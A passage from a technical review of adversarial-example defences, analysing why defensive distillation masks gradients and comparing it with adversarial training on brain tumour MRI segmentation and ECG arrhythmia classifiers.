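This flatness arises because training and use happen at different temperatures. During training, the loss depends only on the scores divided by $T$, so a network learns scores about $T$ times as large to become as confident as an ordinary network. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average size of the scores on the digits was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. When the temperature is set back to 1 for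 use, these larger scores are no longer scaled down.

Suppose an ordinary network gives scores of 10, 5 and 0. A network trained at $T = 100$ must give scores of 1,000, 500 and 0 to produce the same probabilities during training. Once the temperature is lowered to 1, the probability of the second class is about $e^{-500}$, or roughly $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit arithmetic that Papernot and colleagues used rounds a number that small to zero, so the first class gets a probability of exactly 1. For the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to each score is the class's probability minus its label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). If the first class is correct, all three gradients are zero. FGSM then returns the image unchanged because the sign of zero is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

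Multiplying every score by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes, because the largest score stays the largest. A perturbation that caused a misclassification before still causes one. A real distilled network learns from different labels than an ordinary one, so its scores are not an exact multiple of the ordinary network's, and its boundaries may shift somewhat. But the enlarged scores are enough to stall a gradient attack even if the boundaries do not move.

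The 2015 paper already contained a hint of this saturation. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over all test photographs, counting each wrong answer as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$, where accuracy was 81.39%, so the network's average confidence in its correct answers was about 99.6%. The researchers presented the rise as a benefit, but in a clinic it could be a drawback, because a doctor can't use confidence scores to pick out doubtful cases if nearly every case scores close to 100%.

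Saturation may also explain the result of a side experiment in the same paper. Papernot and colleagues replaced the recorded probabilities with fixed values: 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others. The attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts. They inferred that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes had provided the protection. But if they trained this network at the ordinary temperature, training would not have inflated its scores, and the attack would have had normal gradients to follow.

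### The attacks that succeeded

Carlini and Wagner's first attack, in July 2016, was a small modification of JSMA. They divided the distilled network's scores by $T$ before computing the probabilities, which restored the gradients, and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. On digits at $T = 100$, the modified attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but they found no sign of the protection that Papernot and colleagues had reported.

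A month later they released a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, searched for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

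The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target, and with $\kappa = 0$ it reaches zero when the target's score matches the highest of the others. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack finds a good value by repeated trial. Since $f$ uses the raw scores, the calculation skips the step that saturates. If the scores are 100 times as large, $f$ is about 100 times as large, and a smaller $c$ compensates.

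Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack. One minimises the number of changed pixels, one the total size of the change ($\ell_2$) and one the largest change to any one value ($\ell_\infty$). All three succeeded on 100% of images, both digits and photographs, against networks distilled at $T = 100$, where the earlier attacks they tried all failed.

The 100% needs some care, because it counts a success however large the change. The average distances, for wrong classes picked at random, are more informative:

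| What the attack minimises | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Total change ($\ell_2$) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This seems fair for the digits but a little harsh for the photographs, where the attack needed nearly twice as large a change on two of the three measures. With a perturbation limit between 0.013 and 0.023, the distilled network would probably have scored better than the ordinary one. But it was still fragile, since a change of 0.023 is only about six of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

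They also tested whether the temperature itself helped. With JSMA, they reproduced the original result on digits, where the attack's success rate falls sharply as $T$ rises from 1 to 100. With their own $\ell_2$ attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was unrelated to the temperature (correlation −0.05). The higher temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples any further away.

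Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed against distilled networks after they divided the scores by $T$, and wrote that they could not explain why. Vanishing gradients therefore do not fully explain why one-step attacks fail. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that methods much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's optimisation also get past distillation. Resistance to FGSM is thus weak evidence that a distilled clinical model is robust, even if the tester has corrected for the temperature.

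Transfer attacks avoid the problem because they take no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary digit-recognition network and tried them on a distilled one. They used $\kappa$ to control the margin by which the first network scored the wrong class above the others. At $\kappa = 0$ an example only just crosses the first network's boundary and may not cross the second network's, which is slightly different. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the example further past the boundary. Between two ordinary networks, nearly every example transferred at $\kappa = 20$. Against the distilled network, the attack needed a larger $\kappa$ but still worked, with the transfer rate reaching 100% at $\kappa = 40$.

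### Gradient masking

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

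Defensive distillation was not among the nine, but it fits their description. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Transfer attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some inputs even when the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.
- Random sampling within the perturbation limit finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
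- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

Distillation shows at least the second and third. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled the distilled network every time. The older white-box attacks failed against the distilled network even with no limit on how much they could change the input.

Adversarial training did much better under the same examination. Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, does not mask gradients, and their attacks did not refute its published claims. On CIFAR-10 photographs at $\epsilon = 0.031$, the adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy, while several of the other defences fell to 0%. That accuracy is hardly safe, but it held up against a serious attempt to lower it, unlike the 0.45% attack success rate that made defensive distillation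 well known.

### The extended version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both transfer attacks and optimisation attacks could evade the original method, and they attributed the success of optimisation attacks to gradient masking. Their revised version uses $T = 1$ throughout instead of a high temperature. It also gives the second network an extra class for outliers, so that the network can flag a suspicious input instead of assigning it to a real class.

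The first network trains in the ordinary way. It then processes each training image several times while dropout switches off a random part of its neurons on each pass. If the scores vary a lot from pass to pass, the network is uncertain about that image. With $\sigma(x)$ for this variation and $\sigma_{\max}$ for the largest value in the training set, the new label for image $x$ is

$$k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}.$$

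With $\alpha = 0.9$, the value they chose, an image with half the maximum variation gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. An image with the maximum variation gets 0.1 and 0.9. The second network is trained on these labels, and its loss includes an additional term to deal with very small perturbations.

They tested the defence on handwritten digits only. The defended network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and flagged fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Without the defence, one-step gradient, JSMA and optimisation attacks caused misclassification in 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of cases, respectively. The defended network correctly labelled or flagged a large fraction of the one-step and JSMA examples when the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm was below about 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded in a range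 of settings, and protection weakened as the perturbations grew.

The best evidence for the revised defence is that transfer attacks, whether from undefended substitutes or from substitutes with the same defence, did about as well as white-box attacks. If the defence had only masked the network's gradients, the transfer attacks should have done clearly better. But Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and they used existing attacks instead of designing a new one for the revised defence. Their success rates also combine inputs the network labelled correctly with inputs it flagged. In a hospital, a doctor would still have to read a flagged scan, and only the correct labels would count towards the share of accuracy recovered.

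The revised method drops the raised temperature and replaces the recorded class probabilities with a measure of uncertainty. These changes are large enough that its results can't show that the original method works.

Papernot and McDaniel also suggested combining distillation with adversarial training. That might help, but Athalye and colleagues describe a case in which adding a gradient-masking defence made adversarial training less effective. The defence re-encoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on attacked photographs at $\epsilon = 0.031$. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained against a weak attack because the masking interfered with a strong one. A distilled model could have the same problem if its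 saturated outputs stall the PGD steps that generate its training examples.

Later reviews have mostly repeated the 2016 diagnosis. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that distillation can be seen as gradient masking, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives the same explanation for its failure against attackers without access to the model. The tutorial is the most recent explicit assessment that a brief search found. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that the American standards institute NIST issued in March 2025, does not mention distillation in its executive summary or section headings.

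## Brain tumour segmentation on MRI: both defences against a one-step attack

Few studies have tried adversarial training and distillation on the same clinical network under the same attack. *Robustifying Deep Networks for Medical Image Segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2019) did so on brain scans. Its networks segment tumours, meaning they outline the tumour instead of giving the whole scan one diagnosis.

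The scans came from BraTS 2017, a public challenge in brain tumour segmentation. They include four kinds of MRI image for each of 283 patients with glioma, a common type of brain tumour. Neuroradiologists had labelled every voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) as enhancing tumour, which lights up after an injection of contrast agent, swelling, dead or non-enhancing tumour, or background. The scores refer to three overlapping regions: the whole tumour (all three abnormal labels), the tumour core (the whole tumour without the swelling) and the enhancing tumour alone. Liu and colleagues kept 20% of the patients, about 57, for testing. Their main network was a 3D U-Net, a standard design that shrinks the scan to take in context and then expands it to label each voxel.

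They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the set of voxels the network marks, $P$, and the set the experts marked, $G$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}.$$

The overlap score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). It doesn't count healthy voxels that the network correctly leaves unmarked. This is useful because most of the scan is healthy, so a network that never marked any tumour would still have high accuracy.

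The Dice coefficient doesn't distinguish between missing tumour and marking too much. If a tumour has 1,000 voxels, a network that finds 429 of them and marks nothing else scores 0.60, and so does one that marks all 1,000 plus 1,333 healthy ones. *Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning*, a 2021 evaluation of three brain tumour models, found that FGSM mostly made the models miss tumour, and that they missed more of it as the perturbation grew. Liu and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which the network mistakes normal tissue for tumour.

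### From one label per image to one label per voxel

FGSM needs a single loss to differentiate, but a segmentation network makes a separate prediction for each of about 2.1 million voxels (128 in each direction). The Dice coefficient combines them into one number, but it counts voxels after the network has settled on a label for each, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves it exactly where it was. Liu and colleagues therefore used the soft Dice coefficient, which adds up probabilities instead of counting voxels. For one label it is

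$$D = \frac{2\sum_v p_v\, g_v + \gamma}{\sum_v p_v + \sum_v g_v + \gamma},$$

where $p_v$ is the network's probability for the label at voxel $v$, $g_v$ is 1 if the experts gave that label and 0 if they didn't, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss falls as the soft Dice for the three tumour labels rises. FGSM then works as it does for a classifier, except that the gradient covers about 8.4 million input values, since each voxel has a value in all four MRI images.

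The team also built two iterative attacks. The first, i-FGSM, takes ten smaller steps, much as PGD does. The second, ti-FGSM, pushes the model towards labelling every voxel as dead or non-enhancing tumour.

For distillation, they applied the temperature to the class probabilities at each voxel and trained both networks with the soft Dice loss. They tried temperatures of 20, 100, 500 and 5,000, whereas Papernot and colleagues had stopped at 100.

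With the usual classification loss, the second network does best by reproducing the soft labels, but with soft Dice it generally does better by being more certain than they are. For a single voxel with a soft label of 0.6, ignoring $\gamma$, an output of 0.6 gives a soft Dice of 0.72/1.2 = 0.60, while an output of 1 gives 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and so a lower loss. Over a whole scan, the same calculation for a single label favours pushing each probability towards 0 or 1. The original argument for distillation, that soft labels teach the second network a smoother output, therefore applies poorly here, and most of any benefit would have to come from the high temperature.

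Adversarial training needed less adaptation. Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean scan and the loss on an FGSM version of it, which they regenerated as the network changed. They trained separate networks at perturbation limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They always trained with this one-step attack, whereas Joel and colleagues trained their cancer classifiers with PGD, which takes several steps.

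### Scores with and without a defence

Without a defence, all three attacks did serious damage at a limit of 5% of the maximum image intensity:

| Attack on the undefended 3D U-Net | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.668 | 0.748 |
| FGSM | 0.561 | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| i-FGSM | 0.342 | 0.230 | 0.393 |
| ti-FGSM | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.486 |

The drop of up to 65% in the abstract is a relative drop for the enhancing tumour under i-FGSM. On the tumour core, i-FGSM lowered the score by 0.479 and FGSM by only 0.260, although both attacks had the same limit.

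The defended results, however, cover only FGSM. The table below gives the 3D networks' scores at 0.1, the largest limit in the defence tables. The adversarial training column shows the best score across the three training limits for each region, and the recovered shares are calculated from the Dice scores.

| Region | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, distillation (T = 5,000) | Attacked, best adversarial training | Share recovered by distillation | Share recovered by adversarial training |
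|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.890 | 0.609 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 53% | 56% |
| Tumour core | 0.826 | 0.374 | 0.640 | 0.629 | 59% | 56% |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.670 | 0.301 | 0.522 | 0.462 | 60% | 44% |

Each defence restored roughly half of the performance lost to FGSM. At a limit of 0.05, the shares restored were higher: 62%, 69% and 70% for distillation, and 62%, 61% and 52% for the best adversarial training. As a control, Liu and colleagues also trained a network on scans with random noise. Under attack, it performed better than the undefended network but worse than all the adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training did more than make the networks tolerant of noise.

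Neither defence lowered performance on clean scans by much. Distillation at T = 5,000 reduced the clean Dice score by 0.005 to 0.016, depending on the region, and adversarial training reduced it by 0.002 to 0.033. Some distilled networks scored higher than the undefended one. At T = 500, for example, the clean score for the enhancing tumour rose from 0.670 to 0.704. Longer training may be part of the reason, since the 3D network was normally trained for 100 passes through the data, but the team used 400 for high temperatures.

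### Did distillation do better?

According to the abstract, distillation performed "significantly better than adversarial training approaches". This holds for the enhancing tumour, where distillation led by 0.060, but it led by only 0.011 on the tumour core and trailed adversarial training by 0.007 on the whole tumour. The body of the paper limits the claim to the enhancing tumour and adds that adversarial training might overtake distillation with a better choice of training limit.

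The table also slightly overstates the performance of adversarial training, because each region's best score comes from a different network, trained with a limit of 0.1 for the whole tumour, 0.05 for the core and 0.01 for the enhancing tumour. A hospital would presumably run one network. With the 0.05 network, the scores are 0.752, 0.629 and 0.445, and distillation scores higher on all three regions, though by only 0.006 on the whole tumour. Because the ranking changes with the choice of training limit, it is weak evidence that either defence is better.

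No published test compares the two defences with each other. The p-values appear to compare each defended network with the undefended one, and they are strong evidence that both defences helped against FGSM. But Dice scores varied widely between patients. For the attacked tumour core, the standard deviation was about 0.24 under either defence, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.03 with 57 patients. A test that paired the scores by patient could detect a smaller difference than these standard errors suggest, but a gap of 0.011 is very weak evidence that one defence works better than the other.

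Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 2D U-Net, which labels each slice of the scan separately. At a limit of 0.1, the best adversarial training scored slightly higher than distillation at T = 5,000 on the whole tumour (0.735 against 0.729) and about the same on the core (0.601 against 0.600). On the enhancing tumour, adversarial training raised the attacked score only from 0.376 to 0.432, which was not statistically significant. Distillation raised it to 0.500 at T = 100. At T = 5,000, the attacked score was only 0.457, also not a significant gain, and the clean score fell from 0.629 to 0.567. Distillation therefore did better than adversarial training on the enhancing tumour with both networks, but the temperature that worked best for one network worked poorly for the other.

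### How large the perturbations were

The paper gives inconsistent limits on the size of the attack's perturbations. For the defence experiments, the methods section gives limits from 0 to 0.010 in steps of 0.001, but the tables list 0.05 and 0.1. If the text is right, the perturbations were a tenth as large as the tables suggest, and recovering half of the lost performance is much less impressive.

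The tables are probably right. Liu and colleagues report that distillation gained 0.14, 0.27 and 0.22 under the strongest attack in their graphs, which almost exactly matches the gains in the table at 0.1. They also trained networks at limits up to 0.1 and show example images attacked at 0.03, and both values are outside the range given in the text. A misplaced decimal point in the text would explain the mismatch.

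A limit of 0.1 is large. It is about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image and 50 times the limit that Joel and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues chose 0.05 for the undefended networks so that people couldn't tell the attacked scans from the originals. A perturbation at twice that limit may well be visible, so the shares at 0.05 are more relevant to a covert attack.

A second discrepancy is harder to explain. The undefended 3D network scored 0.748 for the whole tumour on clean images in the attack table and 0.890 in the defence table, although the two tables agree to within 0.005 on the other two regions. The recovered shares above use only the defence table, so the comparison is at least consistent.

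### What a stronger attack might change

Liu and colleagues describe their tests as white-box attacks and show new adversarial images for each defended network, so they avoided the mistake of reusing images built on the undefended one. But all the defended scores come from an attack with one gradient step.

Liu and colleagues write that they used the distillation temperature during training, but they don't give its value at test time. If they reset it to 1, as in the original method, saturated probabilities at many voxels may have stalled the attack. FGSM did lower the distilled network's whole-tumour score from 0.885 to 0.758, so some usable gradient remained. It may have come mainly from the few voxels where the prediction was uncertain, and a perturbation aimed at those would do less damage than one aimed at the whole outline. If the temperature stayed at 5,000, the gradients would be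 tiny, but FGSM uses only their signs, so the test would be fairer.

The scores don't show which of these happened. The attacked score for the tumour core rose with temperature, from 0.521 at T = 20 to 0.640 at T = 5,000. But the original results on handwritten digits also improved with temperature, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the raw scores still defeated the defence. Testing the brain tumour model with the same kind of attack would resolve the question.

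Adversarial training has a different weakness here, because one-step training at limits as large as 0.05 and 0.1 may give no protection against PGD. Liu and colleagues said they planned to investigate label leakage. None of the defended networks in their tables scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones, but this doesn't rule out a distorted gradient.

How far a one-step attack understates a model's vulnerability depends on the task. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, attacked undefended 3D networks at a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. On heart MRI, FGSM lowered a U-Net's Dice score of 0.855 by 0.300, while 20 steps of PGD lowered it by 0.641. For head and neck tumours, the two drops were much closer, at 0.301 and 0.398. An iterated attack on Liu and colleagues' networks would more likely than not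 reduce the shares recovered by the defences, because high-temperature distillation and one-step training have done poorly against better attacks. A reduction isn't certain, since the attack would lower the undefended scores as well as the defended ones.

### Later tests of adversarial training for segmentation

Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, ran a harder test by extending AutoAttack from classification to 3D segmentation. They applied it to the ten CT and MRI tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of 2,633 scans. They counted an attack on a scan as successful if the Dice score fell below half the average clean score for that task. They found that AutoPGD, the gradient attack at the core of AutoAttack, was much stronger than plain PGD. For an undefended network, the area under the curve of Dice score against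 perturbation limit, averaged over the tasks, was 0.48 under PGD and 0.30 under AutoPGD.

Daza and colleagues used "Free" adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation and suits 3D networks. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the input and the parameters, so the method updates the perturbation and the network together. It replays each batch several times (five here) so that the perturbation can build up. This improved robustness on most tasks without much loss on clean scans. It helped most with large structures such as the liver and well-defined ones such as the left atrium of the heart. That fits Liu and colleagues' results, where adversarial training recovered the smallest share of lost performance for the enhancing tumour. Daza and colleagues published the scores for each task only as curves, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate recovered shares.

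In a limited search, the most recent medical result with usable numbers was for lung nodules on CT. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a U-Net that scored 0.867 on clean images. PGD cut this to 0.376, and adversarial training raised it to 0.763, recovering 79% of the loss. Under a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change ($\ell_2$), the score fell only to 0.769, and adversarial training raised it to 0.837, recovering 69% of the loss.

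These shares are higher than those for brain tumours, and in one respect more convincing, because they come from an iterated attack. But Lu and colleagues describe the attack budget only as "standard", without giving the perturbation limit or the number of steps. Their task was also easier. They cropped each image to a box around the nodule with a 10-pixel margin, whereas the BraTS networks had to find the tumour in a scan of the head.

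Lu and colleagues' own method adds noise inside the network during training and filters out some of the fine detail that attacks tend to exploit. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 0.871 under PGD, almost the same as the 0.873 it scored on clean images without adversarial training. Such a small loss under a white-box attack means either that the defence works remarkably well or that the attack failed to find the adversarial examples. They don't report an adaptive attack, which would help to show which explanation is right. Tests outside medicine have become much more demanding. *TsallisPGD* (2026), for example, compares attacks on segmentation models for street scenes and everyday photographs, including models already trained for robustness, and runs each attack for 300 iterations.

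Testing with more attack steps would still not cover every kind of attack. Malik and colleagues used a U-Net to generate adversarial abdominal CT scans and tested them on five other networks. Scans altered with PGD lowered the other networks' Dice scores by only 0.013 on average. Scans altered in the frequency domain, where an attack changes patterns across a block of voxels instead of shifting each voxel within a fixed limit, lowered them by 0.434. An attacker without access to a hospital's network would therefore do far better with the frequency attack, and Liu and colleagues tested neither of their defences against it. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) proposes training on such scans and reports better robustness to both frequency and voxel attacks.

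## Heart-rhythm classification from ECGs: both defences against an attacker who knows them

Liu and colleagues attacked each defended brain tumour network using its own gradients, but the attack took only one step. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two defences on ECGs under attacks with dozens of steps. They ran each attack twice, building it first on the undefended network and then on the defended one. The difference between the two results measures how much a defence relies on the attacker not knowing about it.

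The 8,528 recordings came from the PhysioNet 2017 challenge, a public competition in recognising atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke. Each lasts 9 to 61 seconds and was recorded from a single lead, as on a smartwatch. Of the recordings, 5,076 are normal, 758 show AF, 2,415 show another rhythm and 279 are too noisy to classify. Shao and colleagues cut or padded each one to 30 seconds, or 9,000 values. Their classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network that had been among the best in the challenge. They trained it five times with each defence and averaged the scores.

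### Smooth adversarial perturbations

PGD works poorly as a covert attack on an ECG. It shifts each value up or down by a fixed amount, regardless of the neighbouring values. This adds small square steps, which a heart doesn't produce, to a curve that should be smooth.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, designed the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) to avoid this. The attacker optimises a raw perturbation $u$ but adds only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

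$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u \circledast K_i.$$

The symbol $\circledast$ stands for convolution, which replaces each value of $u$ with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights $K_i$ follow a bell curve. Han and colleagues used five such curves, covering 5 to 19 neighbouring values (up to about 63 milliseconds), and averaged the results. If $u$ jumps between +10 and −10 from one value to the next, the averaging nearly cancels it, so the attack must use slower patterns. It first takes 20 ordinary PGD steps on the recording, then 40 steps on $u$ using gradients that pass through the smoothing.

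The perturbation limit was 10. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives the unit as microvolts, which makes the limit roughly a hundredth of the height of the main spike in a typical heartbeat. Averaging values between −10 and +10 gives a result in the same range, so PGD could also have used any of the smooth perturbations. The best smooth attack therefore can't do more damage than the best unrestricted attack at the same limit, but it is harder to see.

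Han and colleagues tested this by asking two specialists to pick the altered recording from each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for SAP, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. The specialists also compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged an average of 246.5 pairs to show the same class. *ECGadv* (2019), which describes another attack on ECG classifiers, also found that people notice a perturbation less if the attacker optimises for smoothness instead of total size.

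### Attacks built on the undefended and the defended network

In their transfer test, Shao and colleagues built SAP examples on the undefended networks and tested the defended ones on them. They also ran a white-box test, building new examples from each defended network's gradients. This second test is the simplest kind of adaptive attack, because it uses the defended model but doesn't change the attack's method to suit the defence.

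They measured accuracy and the F1 score. F1 for a class is twice the number of recordings the network correctly assigned to it, divided by the number that belong to it plus the number the network assigned to it. If 80 recordings show AF and the network labels 60 as AF, 50 of them correctly, F1 is 100/140, or 0.71. The F1 scores below are averages over the four classes, so the class of 279 noisy recordings counts as much as the class of 5,076 normal ones.

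On clean ECGs, the undefended network has an accuracy of about 0.863 and an F1 score of about 0.774, calculated from the percentage drops that Shao and colleagues report.

| Score | Defence | Transfer test | Recovered share | White-box test | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | 0.426 | | 0.426 | |
| | Distillation | 0.768 | 78% | 0.508 | 19% |
| | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 98% | 0.804 | 86% |
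| F1 | None | 0.284 | | 0.284 | |
| | Distillation | 0.648 | 74% | 0.340 | 11% |
| | Adversarial training | 0.750 | 95% | 0.648 | 74% |

Distillation seemed a reasonable defence in the transfer test, though somewhat worse than adversarial training. In the white-box test, it recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. That 8-point gain may be partly due to chance, since the undefended network's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 7 points. From the transfer test to the white-box test, accuracy fell by 5 points with adversarial training and 26 points with distillation.

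The transfer test is also too easy to pass. It compares undefended networks under attacks built on their own gradients with defended networks under attacks built on a different network. Some of those transferred attacks would have failed against any other network, even an undefended one. By the same comparison, the undefended skin classifier of Finlayson and colleagues would appear to recover 43% of its lost accuracy without any defence, the chest classifier 16% and the eye classifier almost none. Shao and colleagues had five undefended networks and could have measured this effect by building attacks on one and testing them on another. Without that control, there is no way to tell how much of distillation's 78% came from protection and how much from attacks that failed to transfer.

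The F1 shares are lower than the accuracy shares in both tests, by 12 points for adversarial training in the white-box test. This is probably because much of the remaining damage falls on the smaller classes, which include AF. The tables don't break the scores down by class, so they don't show how many AF patients an attacker could still make the adversarially trained network miss.

As expected, plain PGD at the same limit did slightly more damage than SAP, lowering the undefended network's score to 0.391. In the white-box version, distillation scored 0.458 and adversarial training 0.786, which are recovered shares of 14% and 84%. Shao and colleagues had trained only on smooth perturbations, so adversarial training's score is some evidence that its protection extends beyond the attack used in training. The extension is modest because SAP itself begins with PGD steps.

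Neither defence appears to have reduced performance on clean recordings. The drops printed for the transfer test imply clean accuracies of about 0.864 after adversarial training and 0.867 after distillation, and clean F1 scores within a point of the original. On the skin images of Li and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean performance by about 4 to 5 points. The better result on ECGs may be due to a small perturbation limit or to a flaw in how the team prepared the data, described below.

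Shao and colleagues also ran a boundary attack, which needs only the network's final answers. It starts from a recording that the network already assigns to the wrong class and moves it towards the recording under attack as long as the answer stays wrong. They built 250 to 300 examples on each undefended network, and every defended network classified about 88% to 92% of them correctly. The attack stops just across the undefended network's boundary, and that point will often still be on the correct side of another network's boundary.

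They did not run a white-box version of this test because, they explained, examples built on a defended network would fool it by construction, so its accuracy would be uninformative. That is correct, but the size of the perturbation would have been informative. If the boundary attack needs three times as large a perturbation to fool a defended network as it does for an undefended one, the defence has helped. Carlini and Wagner reported distances for this reason when their attack succeeded on every image.

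### Adversarial distillation training and the regularisation baselines

The method that Shao and colleagues proposed combines the two defences. Adversarial distillation training works as follows:

1. Train a first network on clean recordings and smooth adversarial examples, with equal weight and correct labels.
2. Record the first network's output probabilities for the clean training recordings.
3. Train a second network of the same design on clean recordings and new adversarial examples, using the recorded probabilities as labels for both.

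They made the training examples with 5 PGD steps and 5 smoothed steps, and the test examples with 20 and 40. To find out which part of the method mattered, they also trained versions that used adversarial examples for only one of the two networks.

| Training | Accuracy, transfer test | Accuracy, white-box test | Recovered share, white-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, no adversarial examples | 0.768 | 0.508 | 19% |
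| Adversarial examples in the first network only | 0.853 | 0.766 | 78% |
| Adversarial training, one network | 0.855 | 0.804 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples in the second network only | 0.858 | 0.815 | 89% |
| Adversarial examples in both | 0.863 | 0.827 | 92% |

The combined method beat adversarial training by 2.3 points of accuracy and 3.7 points of F1 in the white-box test. Each method's accuracy varied by less than a point between training runs, so this variation is unlikely to explain the gain. But all runs used the same test set of about a thousand recordings, so 2.3 points is only about 24 recordings. The combined method also needs about twice the computation of adversarial training, because it trains two networks and attacks every batch for both. Shao and colleagues list shorter training as a goal for future work.

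The most surprising result came from using adversarial examples to train only the first network. The second network wasn't trained on any attacked recordings, yet it scored 0.766, compared with 0.508 for ordinary distillation. The only difference was the probabilities it learned from. An adversarially trained network is probably less certain about recordings near the boundary between two rhythms, and learning from its probabilities may move the second network's boundary further from the recordings. Shao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a stronger attack might shrink the effect.

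The comparison also included two regularisation methods, which add a penalty to the training loss instead of adding attacked recordings to the training data. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients with respect to the input. Noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) regularisation penalises the change that noise causes in the network's raw output scores, relative to the size of those scores. In the transfer test, Jacobian regularisation scored 0.768 and recovered 78% of the score lost to the attack, while NSR scored 0.836 and recovered 94%. In the white-box test, Jacobian regularisation scored 0.422, slightly below the undefended network, while NSR scored 0.734 and recovered 70%.

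The division by the scores may explain why NSR held up so much better. A network can reduce its gradients by shrinking all of its scores, without moving the boundaries between classes. This doesn't change the ratio of gradients to scores, so a network trained with NSR has to reduce its sensitivity in some other way. NSR had done better than adversarial training in earlier ECG work that Shao and colleagues cite, but adversarial training did better in their own white-box test.

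In the transfer test, distillation and Jacobian regularisation both recover 78%, and all the other methods recover more than 90%. In the white-box test, recovery for the same methods ranges from −1% to 92%. A transfer score is therefore nearly useless for choosing between defences, at least on this task.

### Temperature, duplicated recordings and attack strength

Shao and colleagues give the usual explanation of distillation, that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients. But they say that $T$ is 1 unless stated otherwise, and they state no other value for the distillation results. Their distilled networks therefore almost certainly learned from another network's ordinary probabilities. Distillation at $T = 1$ hardly helped in the original experiments by Papernot and colleagues either.

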